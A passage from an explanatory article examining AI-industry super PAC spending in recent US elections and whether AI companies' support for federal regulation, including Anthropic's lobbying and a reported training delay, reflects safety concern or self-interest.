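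| Rep. Jimmy Gomez, California Democrat | Over $1 million against him from Guardrails Alliance | Lost |
| Rep. Valerie Foushee, North Carolina Democrat | About $1.6 million in support from Public First's Democratic arm | Won her March primary narrowly |

Most of the candidates that Leading the Future backed in competitive races lost. An NBC exit poll that Lau and colleagues cite found that AI and data centers weighed heavily on the choices of more than half of voters. However, the three Republicans in the table lost in a landslide for the other party, which may explain their defeats better than a backlash against the industry's candidates. PaidForPolitics' *Scorecard*, which uses federal filings, shows that the Republican group SLF PAC spent $345.1 million on general-election races and that only 3% of it backed winners, compared with 100% for its Democratic counterpart, WinSenate. Gomez's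 defeat is harder to attribute to the landslide, because he lost in a very good year for Democrats.

Leading the Future spent most of its money on candidates who expected to win, and dozens of them did. Such spending changes few election results, but it can earn goodwill from the people who will write the next bill. The best evidence of its influence will be whether those winners vote for preemption. They have not yet had to vote on it in the new Congress.

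### What the companies want

An AI company that asks Congress for mandatory national rules may be seeking rules that suit it, or it may know how dangerous its models are and want limits that also bind its rivals. The request alone is therefore weak evidence of the company's motive.

Suppose a three-month delay would cost a developer $1 billion if every rival also delayed, but $6 billion if it delayed alone and its customers could switch to a rival. If the developer values the extra safety at $3 billion, it would gain from a law that delayed everyone but lose by delaying alone. Its support for such a law could be sincere even if it never slowed down by itself. But a developer that did not care about safety might support the same law if it expected the delay to hurt its rivals more than itself.

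Companies sometimes seek regulation that they expect to cope with more easily than their rivals. Philip Morris, the largest American cigarette maker, supported the 2009 law that let the Food and Drug Administration regulate tobacco. Its competitors called the bill the "Marlboro Monopoly Act" because limits on marketing would help Philip Morris's Marlboro, the brand smokers already knew best.

Actions that companies take at their own expense are better evidence of concern. Amodei says Anthropic has delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, and that no incident prompted the delay. If the delay was avoidable, it suggests real concern, though he describes such steps as experiments, not permanent commitments. Anthropic also listed "existential risks to humanity" in the prospectus for its share sale, but this is weaker evidence because companies list risks in prospectuses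 partly to protect themselves from investors' lawsuits.

The federal lobbying is more consistent with self-interest. According to Common Dreams, Bullock wrote on X that Anthropic "has to be judged on the basis of its actions" and had used its influence to support only one federal bill, AEGIS. That draft limited the power of regulators and states, while the proposals in Amodei's November essay would strengthen both. At the state level, Anthropic and OpenAI supported the Illinois audit when other parts of the industry opposed it. Their record is mixed, and they have mostly supported duties they could already meet.

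Amodei has promised to make passing his five principles one of his top priorities. The SAFE AI Act is a good test of that promise because it already includes evaluators inside companies, federal power to block models, limits on the growth of capabilities and a federal floor. It would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, which may go further than Amodei's standard of reasonable care. Lobbying for the bill with the liability clause included would be strong evidence that Anthropic accepts binding limits on itself.
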